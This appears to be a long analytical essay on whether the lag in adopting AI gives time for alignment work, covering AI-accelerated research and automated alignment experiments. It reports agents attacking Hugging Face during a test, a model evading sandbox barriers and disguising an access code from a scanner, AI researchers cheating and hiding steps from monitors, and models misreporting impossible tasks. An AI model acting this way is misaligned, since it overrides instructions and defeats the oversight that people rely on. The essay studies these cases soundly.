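In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI adds two cases that happened before the Hugging Face attack but became public only after it. One involved RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute cites them as evidence that such incidents can go unreported, so the public list may well be incomplete. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents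 became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Even 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, which argues that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, accepts that they did no significant damage. Scientific American also describes the disclosed damage at Hugging Face as limited. But it quotes Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, as saying that although tests like OpenAI's have been normal for years, models are now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

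The agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them, not to gain lasting power. A system trying to take over would have to keep what it gained while people tried to remove it, but these agents lost their access within days. The incidents are even weaker evidence about whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, which would require materials and laboratory work as well as computers.

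People also disagree about how much AI is to blame. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and some experts in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* think the company is wrongly blaming its technology. An article in *Lawfare* accepts that something real happened but places OpenAI's account in a tradition of "criti-hype", in which warnings about the dangers of AI also advertise its power.

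This dispute matters more for deciding how to prevent the next incident than for the third premise, because a careless developer can still cause harm before anyone adopts its system. The incidents show that an unreleased AI can damage an outside organisation. They don't show that the damage could be catastrophic, but they make it unsafe to assume that the first possible catastrophe must come after release.

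### Whether capability is dangerous without power

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed case that serious harm will wait for economic integration. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan tells Mounk that bottlenecks will spread AI's effects, "both good and bad", over decades. The reasoning is in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. For example, an AI that knows how to commit bank fraud can't steal much if it has no network connection and no authority to move money.

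The essay divides loss of control into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume they can't stop the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop the first. They also expect adoption to help, because organisations give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

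The Hugging Face attack partly fits this account. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test rather than while working for a business such as a bank, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their work. But testing was supposed to be the harmless stage, and this test harmed another company. The agents used their capability to get access to Hugging Face's data, which nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face had decided to give them. Organisations can therefore withhold authority from an AI and still fail to keep it from gaining some power.

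The two authors concede part of this in their AI as Normal Technology essay on the incidents. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. This weakens their earlier claim that risks arise mainly from deployment, which anyone hoping the lag gives time for alignment work would most want to rely on.

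They argue that the incidents also support their prediction that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely although the damage was small. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that an AI does nothing suspicious unless it can hide completely. But agents trying to pass a test may have had little reason to wait. A system with long-term aims would have more reason, so we can't infer from the incidents that it would give the same warning.

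Narayanan and Kapoor also propose building defences downstream, at the places where an AI or a person using it would do harm. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological materials whether or not the buyer had help from AI. These defences work against both misuse and misaligned AI, so they are valuable when nobody knows how well a system is aligned.

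Hugging Face's response shows both the value of this approach and one of its difficulties. The company announced the attack within days, before it knew whose agents were responsible. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. The US government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI can also keep it from defenders. More than 40 organisations have since joined an alliance to share open security tools, although Platformer describes it as mostly a lobbying effort.

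In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because an organisation can find and fix flaws in its own systems first. They are now less sure. In a later AI as Normal Technology essay, they say it is plausible that more capable agents will upset this balance, and they call for urgent action without claiming that the balance has already shifted.

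In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects have so far been normal but thinks its cyber and biological risks are not. He favours strong measures, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and they discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

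That reluctance is a serious problem for their position because downstream defences also take time to adopt. Some arrive quickly, as when a software company sends every customer an automatic update. Others require a hospital to replace old computers or a water company to hire security staff, and these are the slow institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe when they predict that AI will take decades to spread. An attacker needs only one capable system and one unprotected target, so slow adoption may leave people exposed to intrusion and misuse for longer.

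## AI development during the lag

The fourth premise of the argument is that a more dangerous system won't arrive while the economy is still adopting the first one. Most of the delays that hold up a hospital or an insurer don't apply to the company that built the AI. It already has the model, generally needs nobody's approval to use it in its own research, and employs the people who know it best. AI development could therefore speed up while most of the economy has barely started to change.

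### A loop without customers

After training a model, a developer gives it to its own researchers, often before release. They use it to write code and run experiments, so they can try more ideas each month. Some of those ideas improve how the developer trains models, so the next model arrives sooner or is better. The researchers then give the new model a larger share of the work. None of this requires outside customers to buy anything, retrain staff or redesign jobs.

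One turn of this loop can be short. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and models like these were speeding up its research. A hospital that decided in July to buy the best model on sale might still have been negotiating the contract when Anthropic finished the third. If one of the three was a more dangerous successor, researchers had at most a few months of usable time for alignment work on its predecessor. Someone has to test each new model to find out whether it is more dangerous, and by then the next one may be nearly ready.

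AI companies face delays too. Experiments take time and need chips, and someone has to check what the AI produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes human code review as a new bottleneck because staff now produce far more code. An automated reviewer therefore reads proposed changes as well. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. The company responded to the bottleneck by using more AI, which a hospital could not do so freely.

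Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on how much each model helps and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the next model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model multiplies the speed of research by 1.5. If each model also requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and a new model appears every 12 months. If the amount of research required grows more slowly, the time between models gets shorter.

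| Extra research each model needs, compared with the last | First three waits | New models within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12, 8.8 and 6.5 months | 5 |
| 20% | 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months | 4 |
| 50% | 12, 12 and 12 months | 3 |
| 100% | 12, 16 and 21.3 months | 2 |

In the top two rows, the acceleration sustains itself without extra money or staff, though it couldn't continue forever because the waits would eventually become shorter than the time it takes to run an experiment. AI speeds up research equally in every row, but in the bottom row progress still slows down. A developer therefore can't establish which case applies by showing that AI helps its researchers. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models which of these cases AI is likely to follow.

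### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson modelled this loop in much more detail in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on risks from AI. His main measure of "takeoff speed" is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. A task therefore counts as readily automatable even if nobody has automated it.

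Davidson treats AI progress as growth in "effective compute", which is the amount of computing that goes into training, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with half as many calculations, effective compute has doubled. For the largest training run:

**effective compute = quality of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent**

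His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. If effective compute roughly triples each year, a factor of 10,000 takes about eight years. Davidson then makes the calculation more realistic in stages:

| Stage of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
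|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, still with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating more tasks as it improves | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary | 3 |

AI speeding up its own development accounts for the difference between 12 years and 5. The last row comes from running the model many times with different plausible inputs. A tenth of the runs took less than 10 months, and another tenth took more than 12 years. Davidson also expects AI to go from matching professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing people at them in less than a year, because AI at the first level would multiply the effort going into algorithms more than tenfold.

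In Davidson's model, AI also speeds up its own development through the wider economy, by improving chips and by raising economic output, which pays for larger training runs. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model ignores the lag between developing AI and deploying it. A long lag would weaken these economic effects, so five years may be too short. It would have much less effect on how AI speeds up the developer's own research.

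Davidson expects the economy to adopt AI more slowly than AI improves. He guesses that, if AI is aligned, going from AI doing 20% of economic tasks to AI doing more than 95% of them would take about ten years. Combined with his three-year median, this implies that AI would be able to do every cognitive task at least seven years before people finished handing those tasks over. Anyone relying on the ten years to make the early systems safe would therefore face much more capable systems for most of that time.

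Erdil, who has worked on estimates of algorithmic progress, criticizes the idea of effective compute, which he thinks researchers understand poorly. Many important improvements to algorithms seem to work only in very large training runs, and finding them takes large experiments. A thousand AI researchers without extra chips might therefore run out of useful things to test. He also thinks a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reading results, so it may not be much easier to automate than other office work. He still thinks a fast loop is possible, and in April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's supply of chips grew no more than twofold.

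Davidson, by contrast, assumed that AI would automate research and development somewhat more easily than the rest of the economy. Developers have since published figures relevant to this assumption.

### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't always better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

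Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next, which matters more for the loop than how fast it writes code. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour while investigating a problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation ended, then judged whether the human or the AI had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 was judged better than the human 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

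Anthropic had picked moments when the human went wrong, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, though it still depends on one Claude model grading the work of other Claude models.

In September the company introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At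 AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was at AL5.

These figures support Davidson's assumption, at least for one company. A year earlier, American workers used generative AI during only about 6% of their working hours, according to Bick and colleagues' survey. But the share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much faster a company gets its next model. If AI leads a quarter of the work, but that quarter wasn't delaying the next model, the model won't be finished any sooner.

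In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), judged that OpenAI's models had stayed at about the same level on real research tasks. According to The Indian Express, the company hopes by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

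### From eight times the code to twice the pace

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster overall because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it.

METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October, examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup.

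METR's figure and the estimate Anthropic reported in August seem to conflict because they use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the earlier pace is set at 1, about 0.7 of the 0.9-point increase would come from AI, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then make Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as fast, which is still less than twice. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

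Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. By Amdahl's law, if half the time to a new model depends on people's work and half on waiting for experiments, making the work 12 times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster.

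The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR itself thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on ordinary work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better than it was.

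Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was ambiguous. The assessment still deserves more weight than the developers' own figures, since METR saw the data and reached its own conclusions, but it covers only one company over one year.

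This doesn't show that the loop already sustains itself. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. But a developer can shorten the time between models without removing people from the loop. METR (2026) had made this point in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A rule that applied only once AI did all the research would miss the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

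METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and its view had changed several times during the assessment.

### Nine doublings in three years

METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. A model from early 2025 could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and one from early 2026 could manage 12-hour tasks, which is three doublings in a year.

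If this continued, a three-year deployment lag would contain nine doublings, and tasks would become 2⁹, or 512, times as long. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Tasks become longer by | A 16-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times | About 4 years of full-time work |
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 times | About 14 weeks |
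| 12 months | 3 | 8 times | About 3 weeks |

If a firm took three years to adopt a system that can do two days' work, then on the top row, developers would by that time have a system that could do four years' work. Alignment researchers who had spent those three years studying the original system would have to find out how many of their results still applied. Even on the bottom row, the newest system could take on tasks eight times as long as the original could.

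This is an extrapolation, and nobody can currently check how accurate it is. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, but it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The trend could have slowed or sped up since then without showing in the data. A 50% success rate is also far below what most firms would accept, though it may be enough for a researcher who can rerun a failed experiment.

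### Whether development depends on customers

The best reply is that developers need money, and most of it has to come from people who find AI useful. If adoption is slow enough, investors may stop paying for larger training runs. Leicht argues more broadly that fast AI progress will create three kinds of problem that slow it down again.

One effect is strain on the developers. A company with hundreds of millions of customers needs support, marketing and legal staff, and may lose the culture that made it good at research. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three effects. Another is a public backlash, which he expects to be stronger if AI takes over jobs suddenly than if it does so over decades.

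The third is competition for chips. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so developers can't quickly get more computing power when demand rises. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research. If customers' use rises by half before more chips arrive, serving them takes 90,000 chips and leaves 10,000 for research.

All three effects are strongest when people adopt AI quickly, so they are a reason to doubt forecasts in which AI transforms both research and the economy within two years. But they don't support the hope that slow adoption will give time for alignment work. The competition for chips counts against that hope, because if customers are slow to adopt AI, the developer in the example keeps its 40,000 chips for research.

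Slow adoption can hold back AI development only by limiting its funding, Leicht argues. He thinks developers couldn't stop selling their best systems and simply keep improving them, because they will soon seek investments worth a sizeable part of a large country's economy, and investors will want to see real effects first.

A lack of money did not seem to be limiting AI developers in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Spending on infrastructure grew too. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77% more on capital projects in 2026 than in 2025.

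Yet economic integration had hardly begun by most measures, and few firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen any effect on productivity. Developers can evidently raise money before most firms reorganise, as long as enough customers pay for subscriptions and coding tools and investors expect more later.

Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, a rate that can't continue for long. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $6.5 trillion, about a third of what Erdil estimates the whole world pays for work that people can do from home. Well before then, Anthropic would need customers to hand over entire jobs to AI, and the slow reorganisation of firms would start to limit its revenue. Leicht's argument could therefore become much stronger in the late 2020s.

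Even then, a shortage of money would slow development without stopping it. Companies would still have the chips they had bought, and METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power. Leicht doubted that AI help with research would matter much, since many companies already had good engineers and still weren't making major advances. METR's finding is evidence against this view. Leicht acknowledged that his argument may not persuade anyone who expects AI to speed up its own software research. Developers did pause some training in 2026, but after security incidents and while revenue was still rising.

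### What the two camps agree on

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with this scenario has been the sharpest public dispute over self-improvement. Later that year, they worked on a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

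Both sides expect AI to spread gradually and behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. When AI automates part of the research process, they expect something else to become the bottleneck, so research will speed up "but not dramatically so". They also agree that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

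Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether a company can reach strong AGI by automating its own research. The first three expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. In 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory can't produce strong AGI by itself, because a system would have to learn from use in the real world, and better algorithms can't remove that limit. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and consider this more likely if AI does come to improve itself recursively.

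Whether slow adoption helps alignment researchers depends largely on which side of this disagreement is right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the most dangerous systems can't be developed until society has put their predecessors to use, so each year of slow adoption probably delays them. If *AI 2027* is right, a company could develop such a system while its customers are still learning to use a model from two years before.

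METR's results don't yet favour either side. Both expected research to speed up before strong AGI, and a doubling of pace is arguably close to the most that "not dramatically" allows. Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks are a poor guide to how well AI can do real jobs, so faster progress on benchmarks gives them little reason to change their minds. Another doubling or two while people still set the direction of research would be harder for them to explain. If the pace levelled off even though AI led most of the work, that would count against *AI 2027*.

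Outsiders would need to know what was happening inside the companies to tell these outcomes apart. The joint statement warns that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and calls for information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers speed up too. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions keep alignment researchers outside the company from knowing why development has sped up, so they can't easily judge how soon the next model will come.

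## What alignment work can be done before wide adoption

The fifth premise is that people spend the lag on alignment work and that the work succeeds. If new systems arrive every few months, as they recently have at Anthropic, researchers get little time with each one, so success depends heavily on how fast they can learn. They would be able to study a highly capable system and use its help with the research, which nobody working on alignment before the capability date could do. But they would have little evidence about how it behaves in hospitals, banks and government offices, because those places adopt new technology slowly.

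### The system itself

Before a highly capable system exists, researchers have to experiment on weaker ones and hope the results will apply to it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) expects alignment research to become more valuable as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will be more confident that they are studying the right kind of AI. For example, someone who spends two years learning to interpret one type of model loses part of that work if developers switch to another.

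Once the system exists, researchers can test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, including some that seem to offer a chance to cheat unobserved. They can also examine its internal calculations while it answers, or retrain a copy and see whether an unwanted behaviour returns. Much of this requires direct access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. During internal deployment, only the developer's staff and people the developer invites have that access.

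Nobody can safely run the most informative experiment, which would be to give an AI system real power and see whether it abuses that power. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, that researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty. Researchers then have to judge how much a good result on the substitute reveals about the real system.

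### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The other advantage is help from AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as it already speeds up the development of new models.

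*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of a small open-weight model, one at a time. The misbehaviours included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, seeking power, revealing private information, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

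Four copies of Claude first surveyed the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and sent its code to a monitor, which was also a copy of Claude. If the monitor approved the code, the copy that submitted it trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the outcome and posted it where all five copies could see and build on it.

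Chen and colleagues measured success on three to five public tests for each fault:

**share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)**

A model that improved from 40 to 85 out of 100 closed 75% of the gap to 100. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results on each test, which penalises a method that neglects one of them. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method scored zero overall if any test result failed to improve. Methods that made the model clearly worse at college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions were also rejected.

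Anthropic reports that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test Claude had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost every fault in conversations run by Petri, a tool designed to provoke bad behaviour. When Claude could practise on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

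For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven. Claude took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human proposal. On deception, Claude's best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals from six human researchers averaged 20%. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage because it sets Claude's best methods against the average human proposal. Anthropic puts Claude's lead over the best human proposal on deception at 20%.

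Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while Claude could test a method, see the score and try again, about 150 times for each fault. Taking the best of so many attempts also inflates Claude's score. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and luck typically moved each score by three points, the best would appear to close about 58%.

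Chen and colleagues instead see the experiment as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, Claude searches for methods, and people refine what it finds. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trained on, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving Claude a human idea to start from made no difference on average.

Another experiment came closer to what researchers would need during the lag, an existing system that can help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same Petri audit that measured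 the result, so a separate test might have shown a larger difference between the two versions. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment.

If later systems can do this reliably, a few months of usable time could contain much more alignment work than they do now. But the work would be limited to failures that somebody has already noticed and built a test for, because Claude needs the test to practise on. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title dropped "reliably" and added a restriction to "well-characterized" failures.

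### Failures without a test

No benchmark can directly measure the most important failure here, a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Chen and colleagues also mention new and rare failures as a limitation. They add that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

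Their AI researchers also sometimes cheated, and monitoring found this in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, Claude resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the attempts, because Claude still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

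Bowkis and colleagues argue that AIs doing alignment research could mislead people without trying to. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next. The plan could fail because the AI sabotages it, or because nobody finds a way to align the next system, in which case people would at least know they had failed. They focus on a third possibility, that the research looks convincing but is wrong.

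Developers train AI on human approval, so training removes only the mistakes that people notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might save a test for hidden motives in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could recognize the test from that name. A human reviewer might read every line of the code and never check the file name.

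Combining many studies also provides less assurance when they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each find that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is one in five, and doing a hundred such studies wouldn't reduce it. Copies of one AI have the same weights and training, so they are more likely than separate human teams to share an assumption without anyone noticing.

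AI systems already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. People can catch this fairly easily in code, but it's much harder to catch in a judgement about whether an experiment reveals a system's true aims.

Other sciences correct such mistakes over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether. Physicists gave up this idea after experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity, and nobody died because of the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because people may discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after they have deployed a misaligned AI.

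Slow adoption weakens this objection a little. If only a few cautious firms use the system at first, a wrong assessment may do limited damage and researchers can correct it. But this helps only with mistakes that show up while the stakes are low.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest research that could start before the lag does. For instance, researchers could give an AI the notes from a finished project it hasn't seen and check whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could also have two AIs debate a piece of work in front of non-experts, and see whether the non-experts can spot errors that experts have already found. Since usable time may be short, it makes sense to find out in advance which kinds of AI research people can check.

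### What gradual release reveals

OpenAI has made the best-known case for releasing AI in stages to learn about safety. In its earlier statement on planning for AGI, it said it wanted to deploy less powerful versions first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AGI arrived in a sudden leap, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weaker systems with exaggerated caution. The company says this is why it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so that people can learn how to make the next one safe by using the current one.

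OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. Employees told it to post some results only on their internal chat service, but its task instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barriers around it, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers.

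In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access code. The model split the code into two pieces, disguised them so the scanner wouldn't recognise the code, and rejoined them later. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, partly because each step could look harmless alone.

OpenAI paused use of the model and built new tests from what had gone wrong. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, although in one case the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' computing resources. The company then restored limited access.

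This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. A fairly small group of employees found the problems, so wide adoption wasn't needed. But the model openly explained that it was avoiding the scanner, and the monitor would have had much less to find if the model had hidden its intentions. The lessons OpenAI had learned from internal use also did not keep its testing safe. It published its account on 20 July, and a day later it confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test.

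Some failures are hard to find until a system has many users. If a system does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. If the public gives the same system ten million tasks a day, the problem will occur about ten times a day. Other failures depend on the setting, as with Epic's sepsis model, which looked accurate until doctors used it on real wards. Slow adoption therefore leaves researchers with less evidence. If hospitals didn't use a system for ten years, researchers would have few examples of how it fails in a hospital.

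If those hospitals then rushed to adopt AI, they would meet many of its failures at once. Alignment research would benefit more if a few hospitals started early, under close supervision, and reported what went wrong. OpenAI similarly proposes that it might deploy risky systems only in restricted settings or to trusted users.

Gradual release can also become an excuse for releasing models before their risks are understood. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. He argued that its statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company that follows such a rule would learn a lot from its releases, but it would discover some dangers only after a release had caused harm.

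How much industry learns in this way also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that in a slow takeoff many alignment problems would first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies would work on those problems because they made products worse, so people worried about catastrophe should look for the parts of alignment that companies are likely to neglect. In a fast takeoff, the danger would never become much more obvious than it already was, and the people worried about it would have to do most of the work themselves.

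By 2026 AI was already an important business, and companies were paying for research on many alignment problems. So Shlegeris's reasoning implies that the time before wide adoption is best spent on the failures that customers don't notice.

### Whether firms will insist on alignment

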